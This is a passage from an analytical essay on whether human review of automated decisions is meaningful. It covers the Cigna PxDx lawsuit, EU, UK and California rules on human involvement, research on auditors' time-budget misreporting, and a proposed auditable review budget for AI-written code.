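Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the patients affected. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that his doctor had ordered for bone pain, although the test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful appeals would be weak evidence that few denials were wrong.

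### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and said it had used the process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where both sides set out their arguments, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They said doctors approved a denial only after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. They also quoted ProPublica as reporting that PxDx identified claims Cigna "had a right to deny", but in the article that sentence reads as a summary of Muney's view, not the reporters' own finding.

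Cigna's case is most plausible for a batch of 50 claims for the same test with the same unaccepted diagnosis. A doctor who knows the policy could think about the first claim and apply the answer to the other 49, so dividing the total time by 50 would understate the care taken. But this reasoning holds only if nothing in a patient's file could change the answer. Van Terheyden's file did change it, and two former Cigna doctors said the flagged claims didn't even include the patient's gender.

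### What the court decided

Six patients sued in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of their case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*).

| What the patients claimed | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna owed them money for the tests | Dismissed for all six | They had not identified terms in their plans that covered the tests |
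| Cigna broke its duty to follow the plans | Continued for three | The plans said a medical director would decide |
| Cigna broke a California law requiring a qualified professional to decide | Continued for two | On the facts alleged, PxDx made the decision |

Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they approved each denial. The judge rejected this reading of the plans, which would let software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On the California claim, he reasoned that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the software.

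At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge has to assume that the patients' factual allegations are true. He therefore ruled that the patients would have a valid claim if the reviews took 1.2 seconds, without deciding whether they did. His dismissal of the first claim also shows a limit of review time as evidence, because a very short review suggests that the process was a sham but does not show that the patient had a right to the money.

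Three patients lost their second and third claims because they couldn't show that PxDx had handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces its own letter and that the patients' files contained no such letter. The patients suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but had no evidence. Someone who receives a denial can rarely tell how long anyone spent on it, because the company holds the records.

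The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed one of the remaining patients from the case in August 2026, leaving two. Only one of them still has a claim under California law, because the other sued too late. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed giving the patients until 29 October to ask the court to let them represent a larger class, and Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, but no court had ruled on whether the 1.2-second figure was right. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

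### What a very short review can prove

At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. A few reviews may have taken much longer than the 1.2-second average, but the total time limits how many. If the doctors spent 360,000 seconds in total and a proper review takes at least T seconds, they can have properly reviewed at most 360,000 / T claims, even if they spent no time on the others.

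| Time needed for a proper review | Most claims that could have received one | Share of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 36,000 | 12% |
| 30 seconds | 12,000 | 4% |
| 1 minute | 6,000 | 2% |
| 5 minutes | 1,200 | 0.4% |

This conclusion would hold even if the reported average were far too low. If the true average was 12 seconds, at most 4% of the claims could have received five minutes. Cigna could defend the reviews better by arguing that a proper review of these claims takes only a second or two than by disputing the exact average.

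A short average review time can be strong evidence that nobody read the files, but a long average is only weak evidence that somebody did, because doctors can leave files open without reading them.

### What other laws require

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company can avoid this rule by involving a person, so it has a reason to involve one as little as possible. In 2018 guidelines, EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this by requiring more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also tell companies to record how much people are involved and at what stage.

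In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not established the reviewers' qualifications. A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021, so judges can disagree about whether the same review was meaningful.

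Later in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court considered how often a poor score led to a refusal, not how long the lender's staff spent on each application.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. Providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. The article's one numerical requirement covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The system's log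 must record who verified the match and when each use of the system began and ended, but it need not record how long they spent checking.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Companies can make more decisions this way than before, but they have to offer safeguards, including a chance to have a person intervene. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, although ministers can make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement. They could presumably set a minimum review time this way, without a new Act.

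In guidance written before the Act, the UK's data protection regulator advises organisations to track how often reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated. Agreement rates are useful but easy to misread. If a system is wrong 4% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 96% of the time, and someone who approves everything without reading agrees 100% of the time. Even the perfect reviewer has about a 5% chance of agreeing 74 times in a row.

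The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027 to businesses that already use the technology for important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. The rules don't apply if a person is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

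The other rules apply to health insurers and amend the same section of California law that the patients cite against Cigna. Since January 2025, an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" may not deny care as medically unnecessary. A qualified professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Under this wording, it would matter little whether PxDx is an algorithm. Listing what the professional must consider also makes review time better evidence, because a court can ask whether anyone could have considered all of it in 1.2 seconds.

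The time limits in the California section are deadlines. An insurer usually has five business days to decide on a non-urgent treatment request. These limits protect patients from delay, but they put pressure on reviewers to hurry, as the FDA's deadlines may have done.

| Rules | Minimum time or maximum workload | Record of human review | Test of whether reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | None | Guidelines ask for the degree and stage of involvement | None |
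| AI Act, Article 14 | None | Names of those who verify some biometric matches | None |
| UK, 2025 Act | None | Guidance suggests tracking how often reviewers disagree | None |
| California, automated decisions | None | None for each review | None |
| California, health insurers | None | None of time spent | Periodic checks cover the software, not the reviewer |

None of these rules would normally cover the online shop's refund code, because they apply to decisions about people or uses of AI that the EU considers high-risk. The law sets no specific standard of human review for most AI-written code and reports.

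### Whether the law should set a minimum

The best reason not to set a number is that the work varies so much. Confirming that a claim has a missing code may take only seconds, but deciding whether an unusual cancer treatment is necessary may take hours. A five-minute minimum would waste time on the first and be far too short for the second. Better tools can also make a number obsolete, as they did for cervical slides.

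A legal minimum can also become a target. Managers who now allow ten minutes might cut this to five if the law required only five, and a company could cite its compliance if a patient complained. An open standard lets a court decide that even an hour was too little, and consider factors other than time, such as whether the reviewer had the right training or ever saw the patient's file.

Under an open standard, nobody can be sure when a company has broken the law. A former Cigna official who helped conceive PxDx said the team thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers approved it. Three years after the patients sued, the dispute had produced millions of pages without settling whether Cigna had broken the standard. By contrast, an inspector can detect a breach of the federal limit on cervical slides by dividing one number by another.

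An open standard also gives little help to an employee whose manager wants faster reviews, because it sets no definite legal minimum that the employee can cite. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed requests for Cigna for nearly 15 years. She said she kept finding mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name or body part. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file, which avoided an almost certain denial. But Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on decisions, and Day said her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job.

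The case for a minimum review time is therefore strongest for reviews so short that nobody could have done the work. Lawmakers could set a low minimum and use it only to shift the burden of proof. If a company's reviews fell below it, the company would have to show that its reviewers had considered each file. Longer reviews would not count as evidence of compliance, and the patient could still argue that the review was inadequate. This would reduce the risk of the minimum becoming a target.

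Cigna's reported average review time was below even a ten-second minimum. But an insurer could meet that minimum by making its software wait ten seconds before accepting each signature. For 300,000 denials, that would add about 730 hours of doctors' time, and the doctors could spend none of it reviewing claims. A regulator would still need to re-examine a sample of the denials to find out whether the extra time had made any difference.

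## Whether time records can be trusted, and what an auditable time budget would contain

A minimum review time is useful only if the recorded times are true. Financial auditing offers the most evidence on this, because audit staff have worked to recorded time budgets for decades. An accounting firm allots hours to each part of an audit and lists the required checks. Staff sign off each check when they finish it and record their hours.

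An auditor who runs out of time can report the overrun or ask for a larger budget. The auditor can also leave a false record, either by finishing the work but hiding some of the hours (underreporting) or by signing off a check without doing it (premature sign-off).

### How often auditors falsify the record

Bernardi and Arnold (1996), in *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, gave 494 staff at large US accounting firms a short story. In the story, an auditor checking a client's inventory sees that the time budget is too small, and a supervisor refuses to increase it. Participants estimated how likely the auditor was to take each of four actions.

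| What the auditor does | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Finishes the work and reports all the extra hours | 32.8% |
| Finishes the work and reports some of them | 41.3% |
| Finishes the work and reports none of them | 19.1% |
| Stops when the budget runs out and signs off | 6.8% |

The story was about somebody else because people are reluctant to admit their own misconduct. These figures are therefore participants' beliefs about colleagues, not observed behaviour. Bernardi and Arnold also randomly varied the auditor's reputation. When the auditor was said to miss budgets often, participants thought partial reporting was more likely (44% compared with 39%), but their estimate for premature sign-off stayed at 6.8%.

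Surveys that ask auditors about their own conduct find more premature sign-off. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, found that misconduct rose sharply when budgets seemed unattainable. Pierce and Sweeney (2003), in *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls*, compared their survey of 130 junior and senior auditors in Ireland with Otley and Pierce's survey of 260 senior auditors there.

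| | Otley and Pierce | Pierce and Sweeney |
|---|---|---|
| Hid hours at least sometimes | 55% | 39% |
| Thought auditors in general did so at least sometimes | 90% | 84% |
| Hidden hours, as a share of correctly recorded hours | 10.9% | 5.4% |
| Had ever signed off a check they had not done | 60% | 72% |

In Kelley and Margheim's earlier US survey of 88 auditors, hidden hours came to 3.2% of correctly recorded hours. About 54% admitted to at least one of five practices that threaten quality.

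The true rate of premature sign-off is very uncertain. Pierce and Sweeney cite surveys in which 8% of French auditors and 25% of American ones admitted it. But in *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe*, Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues (2002) cite another American survey in which 78% of 119 seniors admitted doing it within the past year. Only 41% of the auditors Pierce and Sweeney contacted replied, and those who did may have understated their misconduct.

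Some shortcuts leave the time record looking normal. In Pierce and Sweeney's survey, 43% of auditors at least sometimes accepted weak explanations from clients, and 36% chose samples that avoided troublesome items. Auditors who hid hours were hardly more likely than others to sign off unfinished checks (the correlation was 0.07). So even if a company persuaded its reviewers to record every hour honestly, some might still sign off checks they hadn't done.

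### Why a false record makes the next budget worse

An auditor who meets the budget looks efficient. In *Underreporting and premature sign-off in public accounting*, accountants who thought a reward was more likely were more willing to hide hours, but no more willing to sign off unfinished work. Asking for more time is less dependable, since only 33% of Pierce and Sweeney's respondents said they at least sometimes requested a larger budget and got it.

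Bernardi and Arnold, like Arnold and colleagues, explain that managers then use the false record to set the next budget. Suppose an audit takes 100 hours but has a budget of 80, and the staff record 80. The manager concludes that they met the budget and cuts it by 5% a year. By the third annual audit, the budget is 72 hours, and the staff have to hide 28 hours instead of 20, although the work hasn't changed.

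The same misreporting would distort a measured detection rate. Suppose the online shop's reviewers find 70% of errors in 30 minutes but record only 20 minutes because that is the budget. The shop would conclude that 20 minutes is enough to find 70%. If the detection curve has no ceiling, reviewers who stopped at 20 minutes would find only 55%.

An average understatement of 5% would hardly matter by itself, but Otley and Pierce's results suggest that false records are most common where budgets are tightest, which is where a manager most needs accurate ones.

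For *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (2022), Nehme, Michael and Haslam surveyed 145 staff at the four largest audit firms in the UK. Respondents said that auditors knowingly hid hours, usually by recording them as time not chargeable to a client or by working in their own time. They mostly denied recording checks they had not done, but the researchers had arranged the survey through the firms, which may have discouraged them from admitting it. One senior auditor complained that the time booked for audits "assumes that employees will face no challenges".

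Scrapping time budgets wouldn't remove time pressure. Kelly, Margheim and Pattison found in *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure* that senior auditors felt pressure from deadlines more often than from budgets.

Reviewers of AI output would have a reason to record too little time if their manager wants fast reviews, and too much if the law sets a minimum. A reviewer under both pressures would do best to record exactly the minimum every time, so identical times should make an inspector suspicious.

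### An attempt to make auditors' hours public

The PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) would have required firms that audit larger US-listed companies to publish figures on their workloads and hours. These included the average weekly hours of senior staff, their share of the hours on each audit, and how much of the work took place before the client's year-end. Investors could then have seen whether an audit team was unusually overworked.

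The PCAOB acknowledged that these were only proxies, since nobody can directly measure care or scepticism. It also dropped a proposed measure of hours spent on the riskiest areas, which would have come closest to showing whether auditors spent their time where it was needed.

The workload figures would have come largely from the firms' own timekeeping systems. The measure covered all work, so the figures would have included hours that staff moved to a non-chargeable code, but they would have missed hours that staff never recorded. Unrecorded hours made up 60% of the hidden hours in Pierce and Sweeney's survey.

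The rules never took effect. They needed the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and the PCAOB withdrew them on 11 February 2025, according to the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reports that most of the accounting industry had opposed the rules, and that the PCAOB wanted any final version to have the support of the SEC, whose views were very different under President Trump. The main US accountants' association had argued that the requirements would harm investors and capital markets, and it called the decision to withdraw them "the right one".

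In June 2026 the PCAOB, by then under new leaders, asked the public whether it should consider such measures again (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*).

### A software group that kept its review speed under control

A part of Northrop Grumman, the US defence company, had a better experience with recorded review times. *Controlling Peer Reviews During Software Development* (Welch and Tennant, 2008) describes over 6,800 reviews, including more than 5,700 of code, at its site in Melbourne, Florida, between 2004 and 2008. The site had found its review data inconsistent and the results superficial, which it blamed on a lack of attention to managing reviews. It adopted the industry guideline of reviewing about 200 lines an hour.

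The site used control charts, a method from manufacturing. The charts plot each review's hours per line, with upper and lower limits usually set three standard deviations from the average. If the process is stable and the data follow a normal curve, 99.7% of reviews fall between the limits, so a review outside them deserves a closer look.

At first the charts worked badly because a few very slow reviews skewed the data. The charts penalised careful reviewers and had no useful lower limit, so they couldn't flag superficial reviews. For example, if reviews average 0.005 hours per line (200 lines an hour) with a standard deviation of 0.003, the lower limit is 0.005 − 3 × 0.003 = −0.004 hours per line, and no review can take less than zero time.

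Welch and Tennant fixed this by taking logarithms, which made the data close to normal. The limits become

e^(m − 3s) and e^(m + 3s) hours per line,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. If the typical speed is 200 lines an hour and s is 0.5, the limits correspond to about 900 and 45 lines an hour. The chart would then flag the shop's programmer, who reviewed the refund change at 1,200.

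However, control limits describe what reviewers usually do, not what they should do. If everyone at the shop reviewed 1,200 lines an hour, that rate would fall within the limits. The Florida site partly avoided this problem by comparing its reviews with an outside guideline, but the evidence for that guideline is weak.

In March 2007 the site sorted its 106 reviewers into three groups. Only 13 were experienced, worked at a good speed and found many defects. Another 43 were newer. The remaining 50 were experienced but worked faster and found far fewer defects. The site paired weaker reviewers with mentors, ran a training course and improved its checklists and coding standards.

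By June 2008, reviewers were finding 56% more defects per line, and the cost of review had stayed stable. The site also credits the programme with a 12% cut in bugs per release. The share of reviewers in the top group rose by 53%, which Welch and Tennant report as a 53% increase in top-group reviewers. The number in that group rose by 31%, from 13 to 17, while the total number of reviewers fell to 90.

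These results are better evidence for training than for slower review, since the typical speed hardly changed. There was no comparison group, and reviewers may have found more defects per line partly because the code contained more of them. Welch and Tennant do not describe any independent check on the recorded hours. Still, the programme shows that a company can keep usable records of review speed for years and act on them.

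### What automatic logs add

Software can record review time without relying on anyone's memory or honesty, but each kind of log answers a narrow question.

| Log | What it can show | How a reviewer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Time the window was open | The most time the person could have spent on the item in that window | Leave it open over lunch |
| Files or pages viewed | Which parts never appeared on the screen | Scroll to the end |
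| Typing and mouse movement | That somebody was at the computer | Type or move the mouse |
| Tests run, with inputs and results | What the person tried | Rerun the supplied example |

In the gym-software experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded keystrokes, mouse movements, gaze and heart rate. When people fixed a silent defect, they spent an average of 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% when they did not fix it. Successful tasks also lasted longer, so the time without typing was roughly 6.7 minutes, compared with 2.5 minutes in unsuccessful tasks. People may have been reading the code or working out what could go wrong during these pauses, but an activity tracker would have recorded them as idle time.

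The other signals were no more useful. Typing speed, mouse movement, heart rate and breathing did not distinguish success from failure. Across all participants, eyes settled on fewer points per minute when people fixed the defect, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed only one of the two silent defects.

The content of the tests is much more informative. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not cover differences between uppercase and lowercase letters, tried such a case and saw the code fail. Another saw the available tests pass and assumed the code was correct. These two reviews would look alike in a log that recorded only the number of tests. If the log included the inputs and results, a second reviewer could see in a minute which participant had tested the requirement.

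### Objections to monitoring reviewers

Reviewers have good reason to dislike being timed, because detailed tracking is intrusive and managers can use it to demand more speed, as Debby Day said Cigna did. But the most intrusive measures in the gym-software experiment were also among the least useful, so a company could leave out gaze, heart rate and keystrokes and lose little. It would need to record only when each review started and ended, which tests the reviewer ran and what the reviewer decided.

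A harder objection is that people will distort any record that affects their pay. Northrop Grumman's site addressed part of this problem by not judging the code's author by the number of defects found, so that reviewers would feel free to report things they weren't sure about. It did study individual reviewers, but said this was to train them.

The shop could also show managers only team totals and have someone outside the team check individual records against the daily limit. In a team of five, a manager could often guess whose records caused a bad total, so the shop should promise in writing not to use the records for pay or dismissal. That promise would need an exception for deliberate falsification, because otherwise the records would have no protection against it.

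Accurate records can also protect reviewers. Much of the time auditors hid was unpaid work on evenings and weekends, and hiding it removed the best evidence that their budgets were too small. One auditor told Nehme and colleagues that in the busy season "we may have no life besides continuous work".

### A synthesis: six parts of an auditable budget

An auditable budget would need a unit of work, a rate based on measured detection, a daily cap, records that are hard to alter, random second reviews, and a rule for what happens when detection falls. This list combines practices from separate fields and has not been tested as a design. The law already requires most of these parts in cervical screening, but nobody derived the rate from measured detection.

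Suppose the shop has five reviewers and 200 AI-written changes a week, none longer than 100 lines. Forty affect payments, 100 affect ordinary features and 60 only change labels. As with the more accurate AI system, 4% contain an error. An error costs $5,000 in a payment change, $2,000 in an ordinary one and $50 in a label. In tests with planted errors, reviewers found 50% of the errors in payment and ordinary changes after 20 minutes, 70% after 40 and 78% after 60. The shop assumes the same rates for labels. Reviewers cost $90 an hour, so each 20 minutes of review costs $30.

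| Minutes of review | Cost | Loss prevented, payment change | Ordinary change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | $30 | $100 | $40 | $1 |
| Next 20 | $30 | $40 | $16 | $0.40 |
| Next 20 | $30 | $16 | $6.40 | $0.16 |

The shop should therefore spend 40 minutes on a payment change, 20 on an ordinary change and none on a label change. It can count 20 minutes as one unit, which makes a payment change two units and an ordinary change one. A change of 101 to 200 lines would count double. If each reviewer is capped at 12 units, or four hours, a day, the five reviewers can handle 300 units a week.

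| Weekly work | Units |
|---|---|
| 40 payment changes | 80 |
| 100 ordinary changes | 100 |
| 6 extra payment changes with planted errors | 12 |
| 8 second reviews of an hour each | 24 |
| Total | 216 |

The first reviews cost $5,400 a week and prevent an expected loss of $9,600. The planted errors and second reviews add $1,080, plus the time to write the planted errors.

If one reviewer is away, the other four can handle 240 units, which is still enough. If two are away, the remaining three can handle only 180, just enough for the first reviews. The shop would then be tempted to drop the planted errors and second reviews when people are most likely to rush. To keep those checks, it would have to delay 36 units of ordinary work, such as 18 payment changes.

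The four-hour cap is a guess. The shop could test it by comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch early and late in the day.

Each part of the budget gives somebody a way to cheat:

| Part | How people could game it | Partial defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | Label a payment change as ordinary, or pack more code into each line | Software assigns the category from the files changed and reformats the code before counting lines |
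| Measured rate | Plant easy errors, or warn reviewers about them | Someone outside the team plants errors modelled on real misses |
| Daily cap | Work off the record, use a colleague's login, or treat 12 units as a target | Software blocks further approvals, and slower reviewers get lower caps |
| Records | Leave the window open, or run pointless tests | The shop keeps an unalterable copy elsewhere, and second reviewers read the tests |
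| Second review | Pick easy changes, or go easy on a colleague | A computer picks changes after approval and hides the first reviewer's name and comments |
| Response to falling detection | Dismiss misses as unfair, or waive the rule | The shop writes the rule in advance and records every waiver |

The records should also let reviewers mark a change as unfinished, without a penalty, and send it back to the queue. Otherwise reviewers face the same choice as auditors whose budget is too small. If many payment changes came back unfinished, the shop would know before any errors reached its customers that 40 minutes was too short.

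The second reviews of eight changes a week should also check the labels, because otherwise nobody would notice a risky change in the wrong category. But these reviews would be very slow to reveal a fall in detection. On these figures, about five errors a week get through, and a random weekly sample of eight changes would include one only about every five weeks. Planted errors would reveal a fall sooner.

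At six a week, the shop would plant 78 errors in a quarter and expect reviewers to catch about 55, or 70%. It could decide in advance to act if they caught fewer than 47. If the detection rate were still 70%, chance alone would trigger the rule in about one of every 40 quarters. A fall to 50% would trigger it about 95% of the time, but a fall to 60% would do so only about half the time.

The shop could first allow 60 minutes for every payment change. The week's work would then rise to 262 units, which five reviewers could handle but four could not, so the shop would have to let the AI system submit fewer changes whenever a reviewer was away. If detection stayed low after another quarter, lack of time would probably not be the main problem. The shop would then need better tests or reviewers who know the payment rules, and it should return to 40 minutes unless the longer reviews were clearly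 finding more errors. It should also measure detection again whenever it switches to a new AI system, because the new system's errors may be harder to spot.

Somebody must have the power to enforce the rule, and it shouldn't be the manager whose bonus depends on releasing changes quickly. In cervical screening, an outside inspector does this job. The shop could give the job to someone who reports directly to the owner, or let a large customer inspect the records as a condition of its contract.
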